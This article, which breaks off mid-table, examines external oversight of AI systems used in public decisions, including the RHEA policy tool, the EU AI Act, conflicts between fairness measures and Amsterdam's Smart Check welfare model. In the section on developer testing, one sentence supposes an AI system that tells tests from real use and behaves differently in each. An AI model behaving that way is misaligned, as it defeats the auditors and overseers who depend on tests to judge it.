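# External oversight of AI systems used in democratic decision-making

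## What does it mean to build an AI system into a democratic decision?

Governments and local authorities use AI systems to help them make decisions. A health ministry can use a model to estimate how closing schools would affect infections. A welfare office can have software score each application for a benefit, and a city council can read an AI-generated summary of what thousands of residents wrote about a new road. These are decision-support systems, which forecast, rank, recommend or summarise for the people who formally take the decision. External oversight means scrutiny of such a system by a body that neither builds nor uses it and does not answer to those who do. A court, a parliament, an audit office or a regulator can fill that role. It is much less settled which of them should, with what powers and at what stage, when a model does part of the reasoning behind a public decision.

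The research system RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI) is a useful example because its designers described how it should fit into a democracy and the limits they saw in their own protections. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* as a way to pool many experts' knowledge on one policy problem. They work at Cognizant AI Labs, the research arm of the IT company Cognizant. RHEA collects policy proposals from human experts, turns each into a neural network, and then breeds the networks in search of policies that do better than the originals. It advises on general policy and makes no judgements about individual people.

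### How RHEA works

RHEA uses two kinds of model. A predictor takes a region's recent infection counts and a plan of restrictions, and estimates infections over the coming weeks. A prescriptor takes only the infection counts and proposes a plan. The predictor then scores that plan, so any error in the predictor carries over into the score of every prescriptor.

Most policies have more than one goal, and in the pandemic case there were two, few infections and low cost. Suppose one plan has cost $c_1$ and predicted cases $a_1$, and another has $c_2$ and $a_2$. The first plan dominates the other if $c_1 \le c_2$ and $a_1 \le a_2$, with at least one strictly smaller. Plans that no other plan dominates make up the Pareto front, along which fewer infections always cost more. An algorithm can find the front, but it cannot determine how much disruption an avoided infection is worth. People have to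 settle that through a democratic decision before there is a policy, though value judgements have also gone into the choice of goals and the way of measuring cost.

The procedure has four steps, which the designers call define, gather, distil and evolve. First, the problem is defined in a fixed format of circumstances, actions and outcomes, so that proposals from very different people can be compared. In the gathering step, experts submit programs called prescriptors, which they can build however they like, from hand-written rules to epidemiological models. Programs this different cannot exchange parts, so in the distilling step the designers query each one many times and train a neural network to imitate its answers. The resulting networks all have the same form. In the last step, an evolutionary algorithm pairs networks, mixes their contents, adds random changes, keeps the offspring that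 score best across both goals, and repeats.

A toy problem in the paper shows how combining experts' proposals can work better than choosing among them. Cost is the number of measures adopted. One specialist proposes measures 1 and 2 for situation A, which earns 1 point of benefit. Another proposes measures 3, 4 and 5 for situation B, also worth 1 point. If a government in situation A adopts both packages, the benefit rises to 2, and adding measure 6, which neither specialist suggested, raises it to 3. In situation B the same six measures earn 4 points, but dropping measure 5 raises the benefit to 5, because measure 6 makes measure 5 redundant and even harmful. Neither picking the best expert for each situation nor taking a weighted blend of experts reaches these combinations. RHEA found the complete Pareto front in every trial. Evolution without the experts' proposals failed to find it reliably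 even with ten measures to choose from, and did worse as the number grew. Meyerson and colleagues designed the scoring rule to contain such interactions, so the example explains the mechanism but doesn't show how often real policies behave this way.

### The pandemic experiment

The real test bed was the Pandemic Response Challenge of 2020 and 2021, a competition run by XPRIZE, an organisation that offers large cash prizes for work on neglected technologies. Teams wrote programs that recommended COVID-19 restrictions for 235 countries, states and regions. The programs could choose from 12 kinds of intervention, including school closures, limits on gatherings, travel restrictions, testing and masks, each with several levels of strictness. The sum of these levels, from 0 to 34, served as the cost of a plan. A single region has about 10<sup>620</sup> possible schedules over 90 days, too many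 to check them all.

The paper reports that 102 teams from 23 countries submitted 169 prescriptors. The count of teams and countries is slightly uncertain, because *Building a Decision-Augmentation Platform to Address Global Issues* (Miikkulainen, Banifatemi and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report whose authors include three of RHEA's designers, mentions 104 teams across 28 countries. After the competition, the designers trained one neural network to copy each prescriptor. They ranked the originals and the copies on infections and on cost, and the two sets of rankings had a correlation of about 0.7 on both measures. They regard this as a success, since many plans score so close together that small differences change the order.

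RHEA added random networks to the 169 copies to make a population of 200, then evolved it for 100 generations in ten separate runs. The networks had to propose restrictions for the 90 days from 12 February 2021 in the 20 regions that had suffered the most deaths. For about 75% of the best expert copies, RHEA found a policy that was at least as good on both infections and cost and better on one of them. Evolution from random starting points sometimes beat the experts too, but much less often.

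No region followed any of these plans. A region cannot carry out dozens of rival plans at once, so the competition had scored its entries with a predictor. Meyerson and colleagues used the same predictor both to steer the evolution and to grade the outcome, so a policy that exploited a mistake in the predictor would have scored as well as one that prevented infections. They also compared RHEA's policies with copies of the experts' work. The correlation was 0.7, so some of the originals may have been better than their copies, which could explain part of RHEA's lead. The 75% supports the claim that RHEA can turn expert proposals into policies that score higher on a particular model of the pandemic. That is a real technical result, but it does not show that a country would have fared better.

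The paper also reports that a decision-maker with a fixed limit on strictness would choose a RHEA policy over the alternatives in nearly 100% of cases, and it treats this share as its most important measure. No officials took part in producing the figure. The designers looked up how strict governments' measures were at the start date and assumed that each government would choose the policy on the combined front nearest to that level. A government that cared which freedoms it restricted, and for whom, would not choose this way.

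The search records which models each final policy descended from, so the designers could calculate how much each expert's model had contributed. Some teams with mediocre scores contributed far more than you would expect from their rank. If that holds elsewhere, an organiser who admits only the experts with the best records loses useful contributions, which is a practical reason, besides the democratic one, to consult widely.

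### From a set of options to a decision someone answers for

In an appendix on ethics, Meyerson and colleagues describe a process that would lead from a Pareto front to a decision. It has four roles (the decision-maker, the experts, the moderators and the public) and runs as follows.

1. The decision-maker defines the problem on which they want help.
2. Experts build models of it and publish them, or publish data from which others can make distilled versions.
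3. Moderators supervise, in the open, what the experts contribute.
4. Members of the public comment. They can suggest what to do in particular circumstances, and they can ask for changes to the models, such as a new input or a different goal.
5. Experts revise their models in response.
6. After enough discussion, the decision-maker consults both the public's suggestions and the models' proposals, and uses the Pareto front to see the main trade-offs.
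7. The decision-maker takes the decision and explains it: what they considered, and why they settled on these actions.

The public would also have an app to try out the models and flag concerns. The closest existing example the designers could name was Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, but it collects predictions rather than proposals for action, and its questions aren't tied to a particular decision-maker.

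The proposal makes decision-makers partly accountable. People are accountable when they have to explain and justify what they did to somebody who is entitled to question and judge it, and when they can face consequences if the judgement is adverse. The proposal is strong on explanation, and stronger than much ordinary policy-making, where officials rarely publish the options they rejected. It also gives the public a place to ask questions. But it sets no penalties of its own. A decision-maker who ignores every comment and offers a thin explanation has broken no rule of the platform, so any penalty has to come from existing elections, courts and parliaments.

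Of the four roles, the moderators come closest to being overseers, but they supervise the experts and have no say over the decision-maker. Whether they would count as external oversight depends on who appoints them and whom they answer to, and the proposal specifies neither. Elsewhere in the appendix, the designers suggest that "an oversight committee" could examine any measure of fairness before the search starts to optimise for it. That is closer to an outside check with a definite task, but the suggestion is only one sentence long and covers only fairness measures.

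The designers write that their framework provides a way to feed democratically sourced knowledge into a decision. They do not claim that public comment alone makes the process democratic. They write that guaranteeing the knowledge really is democratic is a larger and harder civil problem, and that unequal power and unequal access to information are central to it.

### What the designers say is missing

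Internal safeguards are protections built into the system or run by its developer or user, such as a fairness constraint, an explanation tool or a self-assessment. RHEA has several: the search can include fairness among its goals, users can trace a policy back to the proposals it came from, and experts need not hand over their raw data. Meyerson and colleagues say that even together these safeguards "cannot completely solve all issues of ethical deployment". They therefore conclude that those who deploy such a system should integrate it into existing democratic decision-making under "appropriate external oversight", and that any deployment plan should disclose the risks so that people can weigh them against the benefits.

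The passage is three sentences long, and the appendix repeats it almost word for word. It leaves out which body should oversee, what that body could demand to see, and whether it could stop anything. It is also a judgement rather than a finding, since the designers ran no experiment on how far their safeguards reach. There is some reason to believe developers who admit the limits of their own product, because doing so goes against their interest. But the designers gave up little by making this admission. It binds nobody, and a government could quote it approvingly and then appoint no overseer.

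Each of these demands depends on the others, so meeting one in full can still leave most of the problem unsolved. A parliament might carefully debate and approve a pandemic plan even though no independent person had ever examined the predictor behind it. The decision would be democratic but possibly very badly informed. An expert regulator might inspect the predictor thoroughly while a minister used it to decide, without any public debate, how much unemployment to accept in exchange for fewer infections. Neither a parliament nor a regulator can do much if the developer does not disclose the predictor's known weaknesses.

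### What became of Project Resilience

The four roles were meant for a real platform, planned by Project Resilience. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, launched the project on 26 October 2021, according to the event list of ITU's *Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons*, which includes the project. The project planned a "public AI utility", a free online service to help policy-makers anywhere act on the UN's development goals. Miikkulainen and colleagues record that more than 20 volunteers began work on a first version in spring 2022, and that they aimed to open the platform in 2023 or 2024. At the workshop in Geneva in July 2023, participants listed funding and building trust among the obstacles.

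The volunteers produced a working application for land use. In *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, Young, Francon and colleagues (2023) trained a predictor on historical land-use changes and simulations of carbon emissions, then evolved prescriptors for particular locations. The resulting Pareto fronts show the trade-off between carbon emissions and the amount of land that has to change use. They call the result a "proof-of-concept tool".

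The project's current status is less clear because its sponsors describe it differently. ITU's *Project Resilience* page is mostly in the past tense, stating that the utility "was intended to" give policy-makers the insights they needed, but it does not announce a closure. Cognizant's *Project Resilience* page is in the present tense and offers demonstrations on climate policy, COVID-19 restrictions and land use. Neither page is dated. On 4 March 2025, Babak Hodjat, Cognizant's chief AI officer and one of RHEA's designers, was still inviting newcomers to contribute, and offered them a tutorial in *Introducing the Project Resilience Walkthrough* (Hodjat, 2025).

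The platform has kept the four roles, with "technical builders" in place of experts. According to Cognizant, the moderators review and approve the proposals and projects that people submit, so again they check what enters the platform but have no part in what a government does with it. The process depends heavily on public comment, but at least two of the projects show little sign of it. Project Resilience's founding example, *Non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19*, has the note "no discussion yet" under the discussion heading. Project Resilience's *Combat Desertification Programs* lists the circumstances, actions and outcomes that a model would need, but has no data, code, application or discussion.

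ITU, Cognizant and Hodjat's post do not name any government that has taken a binding decision with the project's tools. A government could have used them quietly, but a project looking for volunteers and money would have strong reason to advertise such a user. The nearest link to real decisions is that some teams in the XPRIZE competition were advising local governments at the time, according to Meyerson and colleagues, but with their own models, before RHEA had combined them. The designers also acknowledge that they had not yet tried RHEA with actual users, a kind of research they call "political and civil, rather than computational". As far as the public record shows, no government has carried out this detailed proposal for democratic integration, so evidence about how oversight works in practice has to come from other systems.

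### Three places where AI enters public decisions

Those other systems mostly do a different job from RHEA's, and evidence from one job does not automatically hold for another.

RHEA and the land-use tool give general policy advice. This advice concerns a whole population, and an error in it can affect everyone a little or some group a great deal. Nobody receives an individual decision that they could appeal. Errors are also hard to detect afterwards, because a country that follows one pandemic plan can't observe what would have happened under another. People therefore have to object to such advice mainly through politics, such as public debate, rival experts, the press and elections.

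In decisions about individuals, the software scores or sorts cases, for instance to help an official decide who receives a benefit or whom an inspector should visit. The person affected may be able to appeal, provided they know that a system was involved. Because there are many similar cases, an auditor can also compare them, count mistakes and see whether one group suffers more of them than another. Most of what an outside examiner can measure with confidence concerns these decisions.

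AI also handles what the public tells the government. The United Nations Development Programme's *Guide to Digital Participation Platforms* (2025) describes websites through which residents take part in urban planning, budget priorities and citizens' assemblies, and reports that these are "rapidly introducing AI-powered features" for participants and administrators. If such a feature drops or distorts a point of view, the decision-maker never learns that anyone held it, and the people who held it may never learn this happened. This is a different kind of problem from a bad forecast, because public comment is one way a democracy is supposed to catch bad forecasts. RHEA's process would face the same risk if its organisers used AI to sort the public's comments.

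### What the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places its heaviest duties short of a ban on systems it calls "high-risk", a term based on a system's purpose rather than its capability. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under existing EU law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes access to public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Systems on the list are exempt if they do not materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. The list mostly covers decisions about individuals and does not include general policy advice, so these duties would not ordinarily apply to a system like RHEA.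 The duties are also not yet in effect. Those for the listed purposes were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force six days before that date and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

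## Why are safeguards inside the system not enough?

RHEA's designers wrote that their safeguards could not settle every ethical question, but gave no argument for this. Whether they are right depends on what each safeguard does and which decisions it leaves for someone to make.

### What RHEA's safeguards leave open

RHEA's search works with any goal that a program can compute from the system's behaviour. Fairness can be one of them, but only, as Meyerson and colleagues write, "if impacts on the subgroups can be measured". Suppose a region does not want its restrictions to fall mainly on low-paid workers. If it has figures on how each measure affects their income, RHEA can show how many extra infections would result from spreading the burden more evenly. Without such figures, the search can't account for this. Somebody also has to decide which groups to include and what counts as harm to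 them. The pandemic experiment did not address this, since both of its goals were totals for a whole region. The designers mention that a user could instead include unfairness in the cost figure. Cost would then combine strictness with unfairness, and a reader of the Pareto front could no longer tell how much of each a plan involved.

Users can also set constraints, for example by forbidding plans that close primary schools. Constraints stop the system from proposing plans that a region could never carry out, and they can protect people whom a plan would otherwise hit hard. But a constraint removes options before anyone sees the front. If a government rules out a measure because it is politically awkward, the public will not find out what the measure would have achieved. The software applies a constraint the same way whether a parliament voted for it or an adviser entered it.

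Tracing a policy back to its origins has limits too. The designers calculate each expert's share in the final policies by giving each parent network half the credit for its offspring, each grandparent a quarter, and so on. This measures descent but doesn't show which inherited parts produce a given recommendation. For that, the designers point to methods that extract readable rules from a network, which is feasible when the network is small, as theirs were. An auditor who reads "close workplaces when cases have risen for two weeks" can understand the rule and object if it is absurd, but can't learn from it whether closing workplaces would reduce cases. In *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between explaining a model's output and making a claim about a policy's effect, which requires a specified intervention, an outcome,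 a comparison and defensible assumptions.

Understanding the experts' original models is not enough for users to trust that RHEA's suggestions rest on sensible principles, although the designers also say it is. In their own toy problem, a useful measure became harmful when combined with another, so combining two sensible plans can produce a bad one. Evolution also adds random changes that do not come from any expert.

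The data checks protect privacy, but they don't test whether the data are accurate. In the pandemic competition, each team ran its program on a separate computer, and software verified that the output fitted a fixed format before the organisers pooled it. The format had no room for extra data, so a team that had built its program on confidential health records was unlikely to leak them. A plan based on wrong case counts would still pass this check. The designers suggest that participants could also rate one another's data and models for quality and security, but somebody would then have to decide whose ratings count and what happens to models with low ratings.

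Better data and software could fill some of these gaps, but four arguments suggest that they could not fill all of them. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### A model cannot choose its own goals

Take an invented example in which a system offers three pandemic plans. Plan A has a cost of 10 and leads to 900 cases, plan B costs 16 and leads to 600, and plan C costs 24 and leads to 500. All three are on the Pareto front. To pick one, a government needs a weight $w$ that says how much cost it will accept to avoid one case. It can then add everything up:

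$$\text{total} = \text{cost} + w \times \text{cases}$$

The best plan is the one with the lowest total.

| Plan | Cost | Cases | Total if w = 0.01 | Total if w = 0.05 | Total if w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 900 | **19** | 55 | 100 |
| B | 16 | 600 | 22 | **46** | 76 |
| C | 24 | 500 | 29 | 49 | **74** |

A and B tie when $10 + 900w = 16 + 600w$, which gives $w = 0.02$. B and C tie when $16 + 600w = 24 + 500w$, which gives $w = 0.08$. A is best when $w$ is below 0.02, B when it is between 0.02 and 0.08, and C when it is above 0.08. At the lower threshold, the government treats avoiding 50 cases as worth one unit of cost, and at the upper threshold, avoiding 12.5 cases. Even exact forecasts for all three plans would not settle the choice, because the model does not determine $w$.

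Software could in principle infer $w$ from past decisions, using existing techniques for inferring goals from behaviour. A government that chose plan B, for example, has shown that its weight lay between 0.02 and 0.08. But that weight reflects what an earlier government accepted, perhaps in a panic, and voters may since have removed that government. A survey of the public would be more democratic, but somebody would have to decide whom to ask and how to combine conflicting answers. Mentxaka and colleagues write that evidence about causes can inform democratic judgement but "cannot determine which objectives or trade-offs are legitimate". This is a philosophical claim from a conceptual paper, not an experimental result, but the example above supports it.

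This argument is sound, but it shows only that people have to choose the weight. An elected minister who chose it openly would satisfy it, with no outside body involved. An outside body becomes useful when nobody has noticed that there was a choice. For example, RHEA's measure of cost counts one step of stricter school closures the same as one step of a bigger public information campaign. The designers adopted this as an unbiased way to demonstrate the technology, and they say that a real user should adjust the costs to the region. Until somebody does, the system weighs school closures using a setting chosen for a demonstration.

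### Fairness measures conflict

The second argument comes mainly from decisions about individuals. Suppose software flags some benefit applications for investigation. For any group of applicants, four numbers describe how well it does:

- $p$, the base rate, is the share of the group whose applications really do need investigating.
- $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applications that really do need it.
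- $FNR$, the false negative rate, is the share of applications needing investigation that the software misses.
- $FPR$, the false positive rate, is the share of people with nothing wrong in their application whom the software flags anyway.

These numbers are not independent. It follows from their definitions that

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

Suppose software screens two groups of 1,000 applicants and is equally good for both in the sense that 60% of its flags are correct ($PPV$ = 0.6) and it misses 30% of the applications that need investigating ($FNR$ = 0.3). In the first group the base rate is 30%, so 300 applications need investigating, and the software finds 210 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 350 people in total, 140 of them wrongly. The 700 people with nothing wrong therefore have a 20% chance of an unjustified investigation.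 In the second group the base rate is 50%. The software finds 350 of the 500 applications that need investigating and wrongly flags about 233 of the other 500 people, or about 47%.

An honest applicant in the second group is therefore more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in the first, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the software misses the same share of errors. The developer could reduce the share of honest applicants investigated in the second group to 20% while keeping $PPV$ at 0.6, but only by letting $FNR$ rise to 0.7, missing 70% of that group's errors. Whatever the developer does, the system will treat the groups unequally by at least one of these measures.

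More accurate software makes the conflict smaller. With $PPV$ at 0.95 and $FNR$ at 0.05, the false positive rates are about 2% and 5%, so the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to 3. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. But welfare software is rarely this accurate, and where base rates differ, choosing a measure means choosing who bears the mistakes. A developer can make that choice, and often has to, but there is no technical reason to prefer the developer's choice to anyone else's.

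### A developer's tests share its assumptions and interests

A developer wants its product to pass, which is a reason for caution about its own tests. Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, treat independence as a precondition of auditing because it reduces the risk of collusion and makes it possible to say who is responsible when something fails. They would also accept an audit by a special unit inside a large organisation, if that unit is separate from the normal chain of command. Such a unit reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because its staff still depend on the organisation for their jobs.

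Shared assumptions are harder to deal with because they affect honest people too. For example, an outside auditor who graded RHEA's policies with the designers' own predictor would have repeated any mistakes in it, so it matters whether the auditor brings different data as well as who the auditor is. Mökander and Axente describe a related weakness in traditional audits, which assume that test conditions are close enough to real use. They conclude that when a system changes over time, auditors need to keep monitoring its effects after launch.

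If a system can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the two, more testing of the same kind would not expose the difference. An outside tester would be fooled as easily as the developer unless they could also see records of real use. Simple scoring models can't behave this way, because they always give the same answer to the same input, but their tests can still mislead when the inputs change.

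Whether safeguards inside the system are enough depends on the case. Developers know their systems best and often find serious faults, and some outsiders know too little to find any.

### Legitimacy depends on who decides

Suppose two regions adopt the same pandemic plan and get the same results. In the first, the elected council debated the options and chose the plan, and voters can remove the council. In the second, officials carried out whatever a contractor's software ranked highest, and nobody can say who chose the plan. People in the second region are no worse off, but they still have a complaint about legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that bind other people.

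A serious objection is that results matter more than procedure, and that democracies already leave many decisions to unelected experts, such as central bankers. Mentxaka and colleagues draw on several traditions of democratic theory that would answer this differently. Epistemic democrats value democratic procedures for helping people judge well together, so they have some reason to welcome a machine that judges better. Deliberative and participatory theorists care more about public reasoning and who gets to take part in it. But the central bank example does not support the second region, because a legislature gave the bank its task and can change it, and a governor has to explain the bank's decisions. Mentxaka and colleagues list similar conditions for AI to help representatives do their work, including democratic authorisation of the objectives and clear lines of authority.

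In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a study of how American law controls government agencies, Caputo (2026) argues that outsiders need to understand both the reasoning behind a decision and which official or institution is responsible for it. Software can improve the reasoning and still make it harder to tell who is responsible, since the developer, the supplier of the data, the person who set the weights and the official who signed can each blame another. Caputo adds that understanding a decision doesn't by itself make anyone accountable for it, but that nobody can review or punish what they can't understand or attribute.

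Of the four arguments, this one most directly supports outside scrutiny. People can correct mistakes in their own work, but they can't hold themselves to account. Passing every test it sets for itself does not give a developer the right to decide for other people.

### The test in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department tried harder than most to build a fair system, so Smart Check, its model for decisions about individuals, is a good test of what internal safeguards can do. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations that obtained several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports, one of the three, set out the technical analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

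Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019, the year it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. That scandal, in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, led the government to resign in 2021. In Amsterdam, a caseworker read each new welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Officials hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

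The safeguards were extensive. The team chose a type of model whose scores people can understand, and trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The team also tried to avoid facts that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. The model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, mentions assessments of data protection, human rights and AI risks. It also describes training for staff against automation bias, and a procedure in which one employee checked the model's advice, another investigated and a third made the decision. The city consulted its own data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

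Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, advised the city on behalf of people on benefits. In autumn 2021, officials first showed it their plan for Smart Check, an algorithm to detect fraud in welfare applications. In response to its comments, they used fewer variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, later presented Smart Check as an example of citizen participation. Its two-sentence entry mentions the council's "valuable input" but not its call to stop the experiment.

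#### One model, four verdicts on fairness

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, without affecting the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later compared the model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| What the measure asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Of the people it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
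| What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of the people with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model's results were worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but worse for Dutch applicants on the second, which is $1 - PPV$. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, and the measures are bound to conflict when base rates differ in this way. Even the base rates are open to doubt, because the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" depended partly on the judgement of whoever applied it.

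The city chose the third measure, explaining that it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. This was a reasonable choice, but it was also a political one, and the city's elected council did not vote on it. By this measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

The team knew that the project would end if it could not correct this, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and it did the reverse among the remaining cases. This almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the chosen measure. On the second measure, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap between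 full-time parents and other people, which the city had not checked. A model that does badly on two measures can improve on both, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it concludes that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. The mathematics only rules out equality on all measures at once.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unequal treatment of migrant women, and that equal treatment of migrant women could hide unequal treatment of those in certain postcodes. Nobody can test every combination, so each test depends on somebody's guess about which groups are at risk.

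#### What the live pilot found

In a mid-2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more. It was also no better at finding applications that deserved investigation, although internal tests had suggested a 20% improvement in accuracy. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

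Accounts of the pilot differ. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If that is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers is based on a comparison with their earlier performance.

The training data explains part of the failure. More than half of the cases in it deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a model trained on those cases was likely to flag too many people. A higher threshold would have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance, since 1,600 applications are not many once they are split into groups. Either way, the city's earlier tests had made it more confident in the model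 than the results in real use justified. The city found this out because it kept measuring, so the case is as much evidence for its internal safeguards as against them.

The safeguards did not settle whether the project should continue. People working on it wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop. He later said that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city's own measurements supplied the evidence, but he ended the project because he expected to have to defend it in public. Council members had little part in the project before then. They learned of it only in the month the pilot was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city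 was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

The outcome was mixed for the critics. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that by stopping, the city was also choosing a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on those biases but postponed it several times. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

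The Participation Council didn't last either. In January 2024 the city council withdrew the ordinance that had set it up, because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the two were connected. The rules for a new Advisory Council bar former members of both councils from joining, so the exclusion of Participation Council members may be an ordinary term limit (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). Still, the Participation Council could exist only as long as the city it criticised allowed it to, which makes it a weak example of external oversight.

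### Would better-aligned systems need less oversight?

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. If a system reliably did so and accurately reported its uncertainty, outside inspectors would find fewer problems, so it would make sense to inspect it less often. Oversight can also delay a good system, and a three-year delay fails the people the system could have helped in that time.

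Caputo shows how large these burdens can become. American agencies have to keep records, publish reasons and answer comments. Each requirement made some decision easier to review, but together they made government slower and harder to follow. The federal government took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. Officials had to process 700,000 comments, and the introduction to the rule ran to 200 pages. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Anyone proposing a separate full review of each use would need to explain who would carry it out.

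Caputo proposes changing what overseers look at. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system with its purpose, tests and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, and one evaluation could serve for many decisions. More speculatively, he considers whether progress in alignment and in methods for seeing how models work could one day let people check the substance of an agency's reasoning in ways that are impossible with human officials. That would make oversight cheaper and better, but someone outside the agency would still do it.

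The harder question for this view is whose intentions the system should follow. Amsterdam's welfare department wanted a better way to choose whom to investigate, while the Participation Council wanted no algorithm at all. A perfectly aligned Smart Check would have done what the department wanted without resolving that disagreement. Meyerson and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could help bad actors justify their decisions, and a more obedient system would serve a bad actor better. The problem of self-testing also returns if the only proof that a system is aligned comes from its developer. A government could reasonably relax its checks, but only after outsiders had confirmed that the system was reliable.

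External bodies make mistakes too. Deloitte approved Smart Check, which later failed. The Participation Council saw the danger, but it would have left in place a process that its member Anke van der Vliet also considered discriminatory. If the council could have stopped the project in March 2022, the city would have saved money, but it might never have measured how biased its caseworkers were. So the limits of internal safeguards do not show that any particular outside body would do better. That depends on what the body knows, what it can see and what happens when it is wrong.

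### What would remain if the technology were perfect

If a system's forecasts were always right, it found every option on the Pareto front, and it did exactly what its users told it to, there would be much less reason to worry about developers' tests, because there would be no hidden faults for them to miss. Someone other than the developer would still have to establish that the system was perfect.

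If the system made no mistakes, the conflict between fairness measures would partly disappear. Nobody would face an unjustified investigation, and every measure that counts mistakes would be equal for all groups. But the system would still flag 30% of one group and 50% of another if those were the true rates, and people who think the state should investigate both groups equally often would still object. Somebody would also have to define what deserves investigation, which in Amsterdam was a matter of judgement.

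The other two arguments would still hold. However accurate the forecasts were, the choice between Plans A, B and C would remain, and the people who had to live with the result could still ask who had chosen for them and how to remove that person. Technical inspection could therefore be reduced as systems improve, but someone would still have to authorise the goals and answer for the outcome. Both tasks require a mandate, which even an excellent inspector may not have.

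## Does a human reviewer with power to overrule solve the problem?

The first safeguard in laws on automated decisions is usually a human reviewer rather than an outside inspector. The reviewer is an official who sees the system's output in a particular case and may accept or overrule it. Because the reviewer works for the agency that uses the system, review is an internal safeguard. But unlike a fairness constraint or a data check, a person can notice something that nobody thought to program a check for.

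Requiring human review by law is appealing because it seems to combine software that applies the same rules to everyone with an official who can respond to unusual circumstances. It also spares legislators from deciding how accurate a system has to be before an agency may use it.

### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Because of the word "solely", an agency can argue that Article 22 does not apply if an official approves each result. European regulators say that token approval does not count as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated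 decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 14 of the AI Act is more demanding. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the article as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, it is not yet in effect.

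### Forty-one policies and one assumption

Both articles assume that a reviewer can catch the system's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human review, and compares them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. It identifies three approaches to human review in these policies.

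| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
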